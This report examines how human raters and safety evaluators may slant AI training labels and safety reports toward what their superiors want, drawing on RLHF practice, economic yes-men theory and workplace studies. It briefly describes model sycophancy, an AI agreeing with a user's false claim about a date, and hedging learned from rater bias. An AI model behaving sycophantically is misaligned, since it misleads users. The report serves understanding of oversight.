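# How feedback for AI training is biased by what reporters think their superiors want to hear

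## Who reports to whom when people judge AI systems

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on people to judge what the models produce. Some compare two answers and pick the better one, and the companies use these choices to train models. Others test a model for dangerous abilities and write up what they find, and the companies use these reports to decide whether the model is safe to release. Both the choices and the reports are useful only if people say what they actually think.

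Most people who judge AI systems have a boss, and may shade their judgements towards what the boss seems to want. Staff in firms, armies and government offices have long done the same with bad news. In this report, a *reporter* is anyone whose judgement is passed upward as information, and a *superior* is whoever controls that reporter's pay, work or standing. *Upward distortion* is a change a reporter makes to a report because they expect a superior to welcome or punish its content. Researchers know much more about it in ordinary workplaces than in AI labelling. AI companies' own documents show fairly well who reports to whom, but contain little data on how often anyone distorts a report.

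### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a model when the Suez Canal opened, and the model produces two responses. Response A is only "1869", which is correct. Response B is a friendly paragraph that gives the year as 1896. A *rater*, a reporter paid to label or compare the outputs of an AI system, has to choose between them.

The chip company NVIDIA has published one of the fullest descriptions of this work. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Each rater followed written guidelines, marked one of two AI responses as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. A record of which response a rater judged better is called a *preference label*.

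Agreement with the client can affect who is hired as a rater. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, partly based on how often they agreed with the researchers on a test task. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the researchers used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Raters are selected this way because many comparisons have no clear right answer, so agreement has to stand in for accuracy. The same difficulty was present in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where the researchers explained the task to the contractor Scale AI with instructions and about 100 examples of their own. Agreement is an odd substitute for accuracy, though, because researchers often disagree with each other.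 In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers matched one another 73% of the time, rising to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

A reviewer may check a rater's choice. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, Scale AI gave every annotation at least two human reviews, and NVIDIA then ran its own quality check. A reviewer's disagreement can matter to the rater because such projects also remove raters who perform badly, and reviewers help decide what counts as poor performance.

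The contractor is above the reviewer and has the most direct control over the rater. Scale AI bases pay on the project, the skills required and local living costs, and its own support staff review pay disputes, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). The contractor in turn answers to the client. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training with human feedback, describes how the two agree on detailed instructions, after which the contractor delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. The client expects to discard a larger share of the early batches while both sides calibrate. A client that complains about a batch or threatens not to renew the contract indirectly rewards some labels and punishes others.

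Wang and colleagues found possible evidence of this. Raters managed by Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts ("better"), while verdicts from raters managed by a second contractor, Translated, clustered near a tie. The researchers suggest that Scale AI "might explicitly or implicitly train annotators to give more strong judgments". They also suggest that Translated's raters, who handled the multilingual tasks, may have had easier prompts, on which the responses differed less. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and the pattern concerns how strongly raters preferred a response, not which one they preferred.

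The client then combines the labels. NVIDIA asked three to five raters about each pair, kept the three labels that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those three differed too much. This doesn't directly penalize an outvoted rater, but if four raters liked the friendly paragraph and one noticed the wrong year, the label from the one who noticed is left out of the data. OpenAI's arrangement for InstructGPT had the opposite weakness, because most comparisons came from a single rater, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so one person's leaning could enter the data 36 times from a single ranking.

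From the finished labels the client trains a *reward model*, a model that learns to score responses so that the ones raters preferred come out higher. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives the two responses, and P is the predicted probability that a rater will choose A. P depends only on the gap between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. If the scores are equal, P is 0.5.

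Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, which is about 0.31 if the rater picked A and about 1.31 if the rater picked B. The formula has no term for the rater's reasons, so a choice of B lowers r(A) and raises r(B) whether the rater believed 1896 was correct, never read the year, or was worried about the reviewer.

In the last step, the client trains a second model, the one that will talk to users, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when this model drifted too far from its starting point. If enough raters went along with what their superiors rewarded earlier, that is now part of what the model is trained to produce, even though no superior can punish a rater at this stage. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or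 RLHF.

It is hard to say how closely the newest models follow this route. Many developers now replace some human labels with judgements from other AI models, and Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the mix. In a companion lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert adds that labs normally keep their instructions to raters private, so outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects what the client asked raters for.

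### From a safety test to the boardroom

A written safety evaluation goes through fewer people, and each has more power over the outcome. For example, an evaluator at OpenAI might test whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The evaluator writes up the result for a manager who, as in most companies, influences the evaluator's next assignment and promotion. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders then recommends safeguards, the top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A finding that the model has crossed the "High" threshold holds up deployment until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and that delay would hurt the same people who run the evaluator's workplace.

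Parts of this chain have since changed. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage. The company was also rewriting the framework itself that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Under the newer plans, more decisions depend on written reports, so a single sentence in one can gain or lose a company weeks of training time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report when it argued that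 it did not need to pause its own most capable models.

AI companies also report to regulators. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI puts the results of its risk assessments in a model report used to meet European and Californian rules, and documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI as a whole is then the reporter, and the regulator is the superior, who can punish the company for what the report contains. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input, so it largely decides who else gets a say. The framework also lists employee escalation among the ways of detecting a safety incident, which gives a worried evaluator another route besides the ordinary report.

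Unwelcome information can influence decisions at the top. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit oversight, cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, chair of the board's safety committee, that the committee twice formally requested that a model be delayed. The testimony cannot show whether anybody softened the findings before they reached the committee.

Since November 2026 a few outside assessors have also worked inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI controls the assessors' access and presumably whether they come back, though not their careers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be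 enough* (2026) found the access much more restricted than the "employee level" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Apollo Research did secure permission to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so that readers can discount its findings accordingly.

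### What counts as upward distortion

In the canal example, the rater knows that the canal opened in 1869. But over the past week the reviewer has sent back three labels that favoured curt answers, and the rater takes this as a *cue*, a sign of which answer a superior is likely to prefer. The rater picks the friendly paragraph and leaves the box for incorrect information unticked. This is upward distortion, which requires only the rater's expectation. The reviewer may not have wanted friendlier answers at all, as perhaps the three curt answers were also wrong.

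The same label can also come about for reasons that have nothing to do with the superior's wishes. A rater who misremembers the date and sincerely believes it was 1896 has made an honest error. One who clicks on the longer answer without reading it, to get through more tasks per hour, is putting in low effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that low effort is difficult to catch in this kind of work because there is usually no true label to check against and the finished model's performance reveals little about any one rater. A third rater may trust A less out of prejudice, having taken its clipped English for a foreigner's. A fourth may be steering the model deliberately, picking B because it ends with a plug for a cause the rater supports and the rater hopes the finished model will repeat it.

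In *model sycophancy*, the AI system tells users what they want to hear. For example, a user remarks that the canal surely opened in 1896, and the trained model agrees. This is easy to confuse with rater bias, in which raters report what they think their superiors want to hear.

In principle, researchers can identify upward distortion by keeping the task the same and changing only what the rater expects the superior to do. A rater who was deferring to the reviewer will switch to A on learning that no superior will see the label, whereas the one with the faulty memory will not. Real cases are harder to sort because guessing the expected answer is quick as well as safe, so low effort and deference often go together. Some raters also have no opinion to distort, so a label that looks like deference to the client may sometimes reflect the lack of an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026),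 in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot from whatever the context offers. Removing the least consistent raters from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Slips of memory mostly vary from rater to rater, so the *random error* they cause shrinks when a client averages many labels. But a cue that reaches a whole team pushes everyone's labels in the same direction, and averaging does not remove this *shared bias*.

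### Following a rule and guessing a wish

Raters are supposed to do what the client wants, at least sometimes. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one view set out in the guidelines. If the guideline is to prefer the friendlier of two correct answers, a rater who strongly dislikes friendly chatbots but picks the friendlier answer has not distorted the feedback, because the client asked which answer fits the rule. The rule is written down and is the same for every rater, and the client can change it if the results look bad. Coyne adds that a company has a fair claim to decide the tone of its own product.

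A client that asks a rater a question of fact may not already know the answer. If it asks whether 1896 is correct and the rater says what they think the client wants to hear, the client receives a guess about its own opinion, labelled as independent evidence. If enough raters do this, the guess looks like a consensus.

Coyne describes an extension model, which he finds in the InstructGPT work, where raters stand in for the designers, "mimicking their beliefs about the world or their subjective preferences". Under this model, guessing what the designers think would be the rater's job. But he also points out that the designers may simply want the truth, in which case raters should be good at finding the truth rather than at guessing the designers' views. For a question such as a medication dose, he recommends treating raters as sources of evidence, because the designers know no more than the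 raters do. That seems right for facts. A guideline can also be wrong about a fact, and a rater who openly applies it will then produce bad labels, but the mistake is the client's, and the client can find it in the written guideline.

InstructGPT is a borderline case between following instructions and guessing what the researchers want. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or readiness to admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the trained model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that raters tended to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. A rater who knew what would happen to the pumpkin but preferred the hedged answer could reasonably say that the instructions called for it. But the rater would have had to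 guess whether the researchers wanted humility on questions with obvious answers, and the preference label would be the same whether the rater was following the instructions or guessing what the researchers wanted.

Clients can make such cases easier to sort out. NVIDIA's raters scored correctness separately from their overall preference, so a rater could prefer the friendly paragraph and still record that its date was wrong. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters also record which guideline they relied on for each label. If a rater cited the humility rule in a case about a pumpkin, the client would know that the rule needed rewording. When a rater can cite no rule for a label on a factual question, the rater's own knowledge should have decided it, so those are the labels to check for guesses about what the client wants.

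## Why a rational subordinate repeats the superior's opinion

A rater may earn the most by answering a factual question with their guess at the client's opinion, even if the client wants the truth. Economists have explained why using mathematical models of firms and professional advisers, but these models don't cover AI labelling. They also show only what a self-interested person would do under certain assumptions, not how often people do it.

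### Prendergast's yes men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that use subjective performance evaluation, in which a supervisor's judgement of the work affects what the worker earns. Suppose a supervisor asks a worker to estimate something whose true value she will never learn. She wants him to work hard but cannot see how hard he works. She can only compare his answer with her own, rougher opinion, so she pays him more when the two are close.

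A firm can have good reason to pay a worker a bonus for matching his supervisor's opinion, even if she doesn't enjoy flattery. Her opinion is rough but informative, so a careful estimate will usually be closer to it than a careless one, and the bonus gives him a reason to be careful. But if he can learn something about what she thinks, he can earn the bonus by studying either the question or the supervisor, and a sensible worker does some of both. In Prendergast's account, the worker's wish to conform comes from the firm's need to get effort out of him.

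The theory fits some rating tasks better than others. A reviewer checking when the Suez Canal opened can look it up, so she doesn't need to compare the answer with her own opinion. She is much more like Prendergast's supervisor when she has to judge whether a long legal argument is sound, or when she could check an answer but has 200 more to review that day.

### A worked example

The effect is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are much simpler than a real workplace and are not Prendergast's own.

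An evaluator has to estimate the percentage by which an AI model speeds up a laboratory procedure, and his manager already has an opinion about it. The evaluator's tests have an error variance (average squared error) of 1, so he is typically off by about one percentage point. The manager's opinion has an error variance of 4, so she is typically off by about two. The evaluator can guess her opinion from her remarks in meetings, with an error variance of 1. All these errors are independent, and the prior is flat, meaning that no value seemed more likely than another before anyone looked. The larger the squared gap between the evaluator's report and the manager's opinion, the less she pays him.

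The calculation combines independent estimates of the same thing by weighting each in proportion to the inverse of its error variance. The error variance of the combined estimate is then 1 divided by the sum of those inverses.

Suppose first that the evaluator simply reports what his tests found. The manager combines his finding with her own opinion, and her error variance falls from 4 to

1/(1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8

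But the evaluator's bonus depends on her opinion, not on the truth, so he treats his finding as a clue to her opinion. It is a poor clue, because his own error and hers both lie between the two numbers, and their variances add up to 1 + 4 = 5. His guess from the meetings has a variance of only 1. The rule gives the finding a weight proportional to 1/5 and the guess a weight proportional to 1, which come to 1/6 and 5/6 when scaled to add up to one:

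best-paid report = 1/6 × finding + 5/6 × guess

If his tests point to 20 percent and he guesses that the manager thinks 17 percent, he reports 17.5.

The manager can try to undo this. Suppose she knows how he arrives at his report. She subtracts 5/6 of her own opinion from it, which leaves 1/6 of his finding plus 5/6 of the error in his guess. Multiplying by six recovers his finding, but with five times the guessing error added to it. The variance of that extra error is 5² × 1 = 25, so what she recovers has an error variance of 1 + 25 = 26. Combining it with her own opinion gives

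1/(1/4 + 1/26) ≈ 3.5

She started at 4, and an honest report would have brought her to 0.8.

A manager who takes the report at face value does no worse than the suspicious manager. She gives the report a weight of 4/5 and her own opinion 1/5, as she would with an honest report, and with these numbers she reaches exactly the same estimate. But she believes her error variance is 0.8, which implies a typical error of about 0.9 points, when her typical error is nearly 1.9. The close agreement between the reports and her opinion should make her suspicious, though it may reassure her instead. With honest reports the average squared gap would be 5, and with these it is less than 1.

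The better the evaluator can guess his superior's opinion, the more he slants his report toward it. If his guess has variance v, its weight in his report is 5/(5 + v).

| Variance of the guess around the manager's opinion | Weight on the guess | Manager's error variance after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (she announces her opinion) | 1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5/6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1/5 | 1.4 |
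| No limit (she hides it fully) | 0 | 0.8 |

When the superior hides her opinion completely, the subordinate's own finding is his best clue to it, so he earns the most by reporting that finding honestly, even though the bonus formula has not changed. If she announces her opinion, he repeats it and she learns nothing from his report.

A leaked opinion also greatly weakens the evaluator's incentive to be careful. Suppose carelessness would raise his error variance from 1 to 9. If the manager's opinion is hidden, carelessness raises the expected squared gap from 5 to 13, which costs him a good part of his bonus. If he can guess her opinion with an error variance of 1, carelessness raises the gap only from 5/6 to 13/14 (about 0.83 to 0.93). The manager would have to make the bonus 84 times as steep to give him the same incentive.

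Hiring more evaluators helps if each makes an independent guess, because the guessing errors average out, but it hardly helps if they all heard the same remark in the same meeting. Even with an unlimited number of such evaluators, the manager's error variance falls only from 3.47 to 3.45. The evaluators share this bias even though they are all competent and all looked carefully at the evidence.

### Paying less for agreement

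Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to avoid incentive contracts so that workers stay honest. In the example, an evaluator on a flat salary might become careless, with an error variance of 9, but still report what he finds. The manager's error variance would then be 1/(1/4 + 1/9), or about 2.8, so she would learn more from him than from a diligent evaluator on a bonus. The flat salary remains better until his error variance reaches 26, when he is typically off by about five points instead of one.

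However, shrinking the bonus may achieve nothing. The weight of 5/6 does not depend on the bonus's size, so a purely self-interested evaluator shades his report as much for $10 as for $1,000. A smaller bonus helps only if the evaluator also has a reason to report his actual finding, such as a dislike of misreporting. Suppose he minds a gap between his report and his finding as much as he minds a gap between his report and the manager's opinion. He then reports 18.75, halfway between his finding of 20 and the best-paid report of 17.5, and a manager who knows his habits can reduce her error variance to about 1.1. Real people presumably dislike misreporting to some degree, and the case for weak incentives depends heavily on how much.

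Raters paid the same hourly wage still have a considerable incentive to agree with the reviewer if those who disagree lose the work. When agreement helps decide who is hired, as it did for InstructGPT, or who stays, the effect is much like paying a bonus for it.

Prendergast also expects firms with yes men to make decisions more centrally. In the example, the evaluator's report lowers the manager's error variance only from 4 to 3.5. If the tests took the evaluator several weeks, the manager might reasonably skip them and act on her own opinion.

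Competition between workers can make matters worse. Cummins and Nyman (2013) analyse a tournament in which employees gather private information for an investment decision and the firm rewards them by rank. The contest can turn them into yes men whose decisions agree too much with preconceived notions. The firm's best response may be to offer no prize, but it may also be to offer stronger incentives than would be efficient without the yes-man problem, so the advice to weaken incentives doesn't apply to every workplace. Paying each employee under an individual contract eases the problem.

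*The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (Prendergast, 1999) reviewed the research on pay and found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less evidence that firms design contracts as the theory predicts. At the time, economists still knew little about how firms motivate workers whose output is hard to measure, a group that would include most people who judge AI systems.

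This argument applies when the manager's opinion is only a rough guide to the right answer. When the client's opinion is itself the standard, as with a chatbot's tone, rewarding agreement with it rewards the right answer. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and designing the process differently for each. A company that did this could base annotators' pay on agreement when they judge tone but not when they judge factual accuracy.

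### Asking for the finding and the guess

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a firm does not have to choose between effort and honesty. Under an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker exerts effort and reports truthfully. The firm then achieves the first best, which is the outcome it could reach if it could observe the worker's effort and information directly.

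In the worked example, a contract can encourage both honest reporting and careful testing. Suppose the manager asks the evaluator for two numbers, his finding and his guess at her opinion. She computes a weighted average, with 1/6 of the weight on his finding and 5/6 on his guess, and pays him according to how close the result is to her opinion. If he answers 20 and 17, the average is 17.5, which is what he would have reported under the old contract. He cannot raise his expected pay by lying about either number, and he still has a reason to test carefully, since a better finding brings the average closer to her opinion. The manager now has his honest finding of 20, so her error variance falls to 0.8.

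This contract works only if the manager knows all three variances. Otherwise she will use the wrong weights and give him a reason to correct for them. She also has to keep to the formula. If he expects her to remember the 20 when she decides on promotions, he again has a reason to shift his report toward her opinion. The bonus must still be very steep to make careful work worthwhile, so he must not mind large swings in his pay.

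A subtler weakness is that the evaluator could answer 17.5 and 17.5, which would give the same average and the same pay but hide the disagreement. The manager cannot fix this with any formula that compares his answers only with her opinion. Someone who found 20 and guessed 17 expects her opinion to be 17.5, with the same uncertainty as someone who found 17.5 and guessed 17.5, so any payment that depends on her opinion will look the same to both. The contract makes honesty as profitable as lying, but no more profitable, so even a slight wish to seem agreeable could lead the evaluator to lie. For raters, a form that asked "Which response is more accurate?" and then "Which will the reviewer prefer?" would have the same strength and the same weakness.

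Later theorists have repeatedly found that the obvious way to pay an adviser is not the best one. Köhler (2004) shows that it is generally not optimal to reward an expert for having a recommendation confirmed, and extends the analysis to cases where nobody can verify the truth. The paper suggests that such rewards are common because decision makers don't know the expert's cost of being more precise. *On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022) considers an agent who advises on how much to invest in a project. Paying her to do the research gives her a reason to misreport what she found. She wants to overstate the size of her findings on high-cost projects and understate it on low-cost ones, but not to reverse their direction in either case. The principal does best by committing in advance to ignore extreme recommendations on high-cost projects and mild ones on low-cost projects.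 Pay can therefore produce distortions other than conformity, which a client that looks only for excessive agreement could miss.

### Experts who want to look able

Prendergast's worker slants his report because the supervisor never learns the truth. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that a worker who wants a reputation for accuracy usually won't report honestly even if the supervisor eventually learns the truth and judges him by it. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send and the sender cannot prove them.

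In this model, an expert privately receives evidence about the state of the world and sends a message to an evaluator, who plays the role of the superior. Abler experts receive better evidence, but the expert does not know his own ability. The superior later sees the truth, compares it with his message and revises her opinion of his ability. The expert cares only about that opinion.

Suppose an expert tests whether an AI model is safe, and his tests give the right answer 70% of the time. Before the tests, everyone thought the model was 80% likely to be safe. His tests indicate that it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that it is safe is now

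(0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The tests have made him less confident, but "safe" is still more likely to be correct, so he says "safe" if he wants to be proved right.

Ottaviani and Sørensen give the exact condition for honesty in this two-answer case. If t̄ is the expert's expected ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and q is the prior probability that the model is safe, he reports truthfully only when

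(1 − t̄)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + t̄)/2

The upper limit is also the expert's chance of being right. An expert who is right 70% of the time has an expected ability of 0.4, so he tells the truth only if the prior lies between 30% and 70%. Whatever he found, he would say "safe" above 70% and "dangerous" below 30%. An intelligent superior realises this and learns nothing from his message in either case. Unfortunately, a warning would be most surprising, and often most useful, when everyone already expects the model to be safe.

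With finer-grained evidence, complete honesty is possible only under very special assumptions. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples, experts lean towards what people expected beforehand, because an extreme prediction looks like the product of poor evidence. Their earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (2002), considers evidence that ranges from faint to overwhelming and finds that an expert can credibly send at most two messages. These can convey the direction of his evidence but not its strength. He could tell a company that a model seems more dangerous than expected, but not whether it is slightly or vastly more dangerous.

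This motive differs from the one in Prendergast's theory. It requires only that the superior think better of people who turn out to be right. She need not want a particular answer, or even have an opinion that differs from everyone else's. If the common expectation in a company matches what its leaders hope, an outsider reading the reports could not easily tell whether the staff were pleasing the leaders or protecting their own reputations.

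The theory also assumes that the expert's message has no effect on what the superior later sees. This is often false in safety evaluations. If an evaluator says that a model is dangerous and the company withholds it, nobody may find out whether he was right. If he says that it is safe and the company releases it, events can publicly prove him wrong. Whether this makes him more or less likely to warn depends on how his superiors treat a warning they cannot test. A cautious company might reward it as prudence, while another might well consider only the several weeks of sales it lost.

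Experts who know their own ability may exaggerate rather than conform, because abler people tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so sounding certain can make an expert seem able. This happens when the superior takes the message as the expert's overall conclusion. If she takes it as a report of his evidence alone, he still leans towards the expected answer, but abler experts do so less. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that adding rival experts does not change how each one behaves if their evidence is independent given the truth and each maximizes the expected value of his reputation relative to the others.

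### Bosses who announce their opinions

In Prendergast's model, a supervisor should keep her opinion to herself, at least until she has the report. The economist Robin Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* that real bosses with yes men typically make their opinions clear and let subordinates compare notes. In the worked example, this would make the report worthless. Hanson offers no data, but many people will recognise the behaviour from meetings that opened with the boss's view.

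Hanson suggests two reasons why bosses want their subordinates to agree with them. They may want to display dominance by showing that their subordinates fully support them. Or they may have bosses of their own, who judge them the way they judge their staff. A manager whose subordinates all disagree with her looks incompetent to her own boss, so she makes sure they know what to say. Demanding agreement openly also looks bad, so she claims to welcome dissent while quietly suppressing it. Her boss could probably see through this with a little effort, but may have hired her and would rather not expose a poor choice. Hanson extends the chain to chief executives, who have to impress investors, customers and suppliers.

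Under this second explanation, agreement benefits the manager even if she learns nothing from it, so the problem needs a different fix. Prendergast's supervisor would gladly adopt a rule that hid her opinion from her staff, because she wants the information, but Hanson's manager would find a way round it. A reviewer of AI labels could be in either position. She gains by telling raters the expected answer in advance if the contractor judges her by how rarely they disagree with her, but by keeping quiet if it judges her by whether the labels later prove correct.

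A manager may also have a more innocent reason to speak first. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) studies a manager who may already know something about a project and asks a worker to find out more. Unlike Prendergast's worker, this one benefits when the manager's final estimate is close enough to the truth for the project to go ahead. The paper's example is a drug company whose new drug must pass clinical trials. If the manager shares what she knows, the worker doesn't waste time rediscovering it and can search in more promising places. But he may also work less hard, since the project now depends less on his efforts. She should share when the time saved outweighs the loss of effort, and may prefer to pretend ignorance when it doesn't.

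A worker who knows that managers sometimes pretend to know nothing will suspect it even when his manager really does know nothing, and will put in less effort because he thinks she may already have the answer. For this reason, de Bettignies and Zabojnik find that a manager who could commit to a policy in advance would share information more often than one who decides case by case. One example they give of such a commitment is "open book" management, in which firms show staff their detailed finances. Even a manager who could commit would not always benefit from promising full disclosure. Managers also share less readily when their information is more precise, because workers are then more tempted to rely on it.

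Their result answers only part of Hanson's objection. It explains why a boss might share evidence with a worker before he starts, but it assumes that he benefits only if the final estimate is accurate, so he gains nothing by flattering her. When his pay depends on agreeing with her, telling him her conclusion still makes his report worthless. A client could therefore give raters its evidence, such as a reference text or a list of known errors, without saying which response it prefers.

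Hanson's account also fits better than Prendergast's with conformity on matters unrelated to the job. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012), most workers changed their stated opinions on art or public policy after learning the manager's, although those opinions gave the manager no useful information about the task. One reader replied to Hanson's post that disagreeing with management was more fashionable where they had worked, partly because engineers like to seem cleverer than their bosses. This is only one anecdote, but it is consistent with Ottaviani and Sørensen's finding that people who know they are able may gain by overstating their views.

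## What studies of organisations have found

The theory of yes men predicts that subordinates will slant their reports, and evidence on how often they do comes from psychology laboratories and ordinary workplaces. None of the studies below involved people who judge AI systems, so they show only what such people might do.

The studies also differ in what they count as distortion. Suppose an evaluator finds that an AI model speeds up a laboratory procedure by 20 percent, and knows that his manager hopes for a much lower number. He can leave the result out of his report, write that the model gave "some assistance under certain conditions", or write down 12 percent. Hubbell (2000), in *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?*, distinguishes these responses by which of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation each one breaks. Silence breaks the rule about how much to say, vague wording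 breaks the rule about clarity, and a false figure breaks the rule about truth. She also includes changing the subject, a kind of silence that the listener may not notice.

Some of these forms are harder to catch than others. A manager can expose a false figure by having someone repeat the measurement. A vague sentence is harder to prove wrong because it is usually true under some interpretation, and an omission gives her nothing to check unless she already suspects that something is missing.

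### Bad news between strangers

People hold back bad news even from someone who has no power over them. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the classic demonstration, a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Rosen and Tesser. While each of 36 participants worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and said that another participant, who was out of the room, should phone home for some good news or some bad news. The experimenters then left, supposedly to look for this person. Soon afterwards, an actor playing the missing participant walked in.

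All but one of the 36 participants told the actor that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also said that it was good. When the news was bad, only 26% said that it was bad, even though the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Of the three forms, they measured silence.

A 1972 follow-up found that people were more willing to pass on bad news when it did not concern the listener. Each participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. Both actors left, the message arrived, and one of them came back. When the bystander returned, 85% of participants said that the other person's message had come and whether the news was good or bad. When the person concerned returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news.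 A failed safety test is likewise bad news for the manager who hears about it first, because it delays her product.

Psychologists disagree about whether people withhold bad news because they fear the listener will think less of them or because they don't want to upset anyone. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (2017) reports an experiment with 309 people in which the recipient of the news contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. Participants were most reluctant to share the news when it was bad, and the channel made no difference. The results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern with appearances.

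An older field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), supports the same conclusion. The researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders sent on more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, though only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. They would probably never meet the recipient and had no reason to fear blame. They may have thought good news was more worth the effort of posting. But if some of the reluctance comes from a wish to spare people's feelings, hiding a reporter's name will not remove all of it.

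All these messengers were free to say nothing, but an evaluator has to hand in a report. Head and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to that situation. In it, 35 students played middle managers who were told to pass a vice president's budget decisions to the supervisors below them. The managers delivered bad news in person significantly more often than by memo or telephone, although the researchers had expected them to use written memos when a request had been refused. When the refusal concerned pay rises for staff, the managers chose a meeting about twice as often as the other channels.

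Head and colleagues suggest that a manager who delivers bad news in person can soften it by explaining the cause or offering hope that things will improve. This is a guess, because they recorded which channel the managers chose but not what they said. The managers were also passing news down the hierarchy, not up. Still, a duty to report seems likely to push people from silence towards softer wording, which would make wording the thing to watch in a safety evaluation.

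### Ambition, trust and power

Unlike the strangers in these experiments, a superior has control over the messenger's future. This should matter most to people who badly want promotion, and studies by Read (1962) and Athanassiades (1973, 1974) did find that more ambitious subordinates distorted more of what they told their superiors. Athanassiades saw distortion as a way for subordinates to get what they need.

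However, Gaines found the opposite in 1980. Hubbell attributes the conflict to differences in measurement, because Gaines distinguished several kinds of message while the earlier researchers, she says, asked about distortion in general. In an earlier test, Hubbell found that people in a high-ambition condition tended to produce more truthful messages than people in a low-ambition one, which she counts as partial support for Gaines.

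Both results could also be right, for different bosses. Ambition gives a subordinate a stronger reason to do whatever the superior rewards. The ambitious evaluator therefore has the most to gain from an accurate report if his manager promotes people for being right, or from a slanted one if she promotes people for agreeing with her. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies sorted superiors by what they rewarded.

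The findings on trust are more consistent. Roberts and O'Reilly in 1974, and later Gaines, found that subordinates withheld more from superiors they trusted less. In Hubbell's earlier work, trust had a strong negative relationship with outright falsehoods but only a weak one with the milder forms. If that holds elsewhere, subordinates would tell a trusted manager fewer lies but would be only slightly less likely to leave things out or speak vaguely. Fulk and Mani reported in 1986 that when superiors kept information back, subordinates withheld and distorted more in return.

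*The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations* (Strauss, 2011), a later survey of senior civilian employees of the US Department of the Army, found much less than earlier studies. It asked employees about their inclination to distort bad news. Neither the quality of their relationship with their superior nor any of three personality measures clearly predicted this inclination, though a few weak correlations appeared on two parts of the distortion scale.

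Even where low trust and withholding go together, a survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first. A subordinate may withhold information because he distrusts his manager. Or she may have punished a colleague for bad news, which led him both to start withholding information and to stop trusting her.

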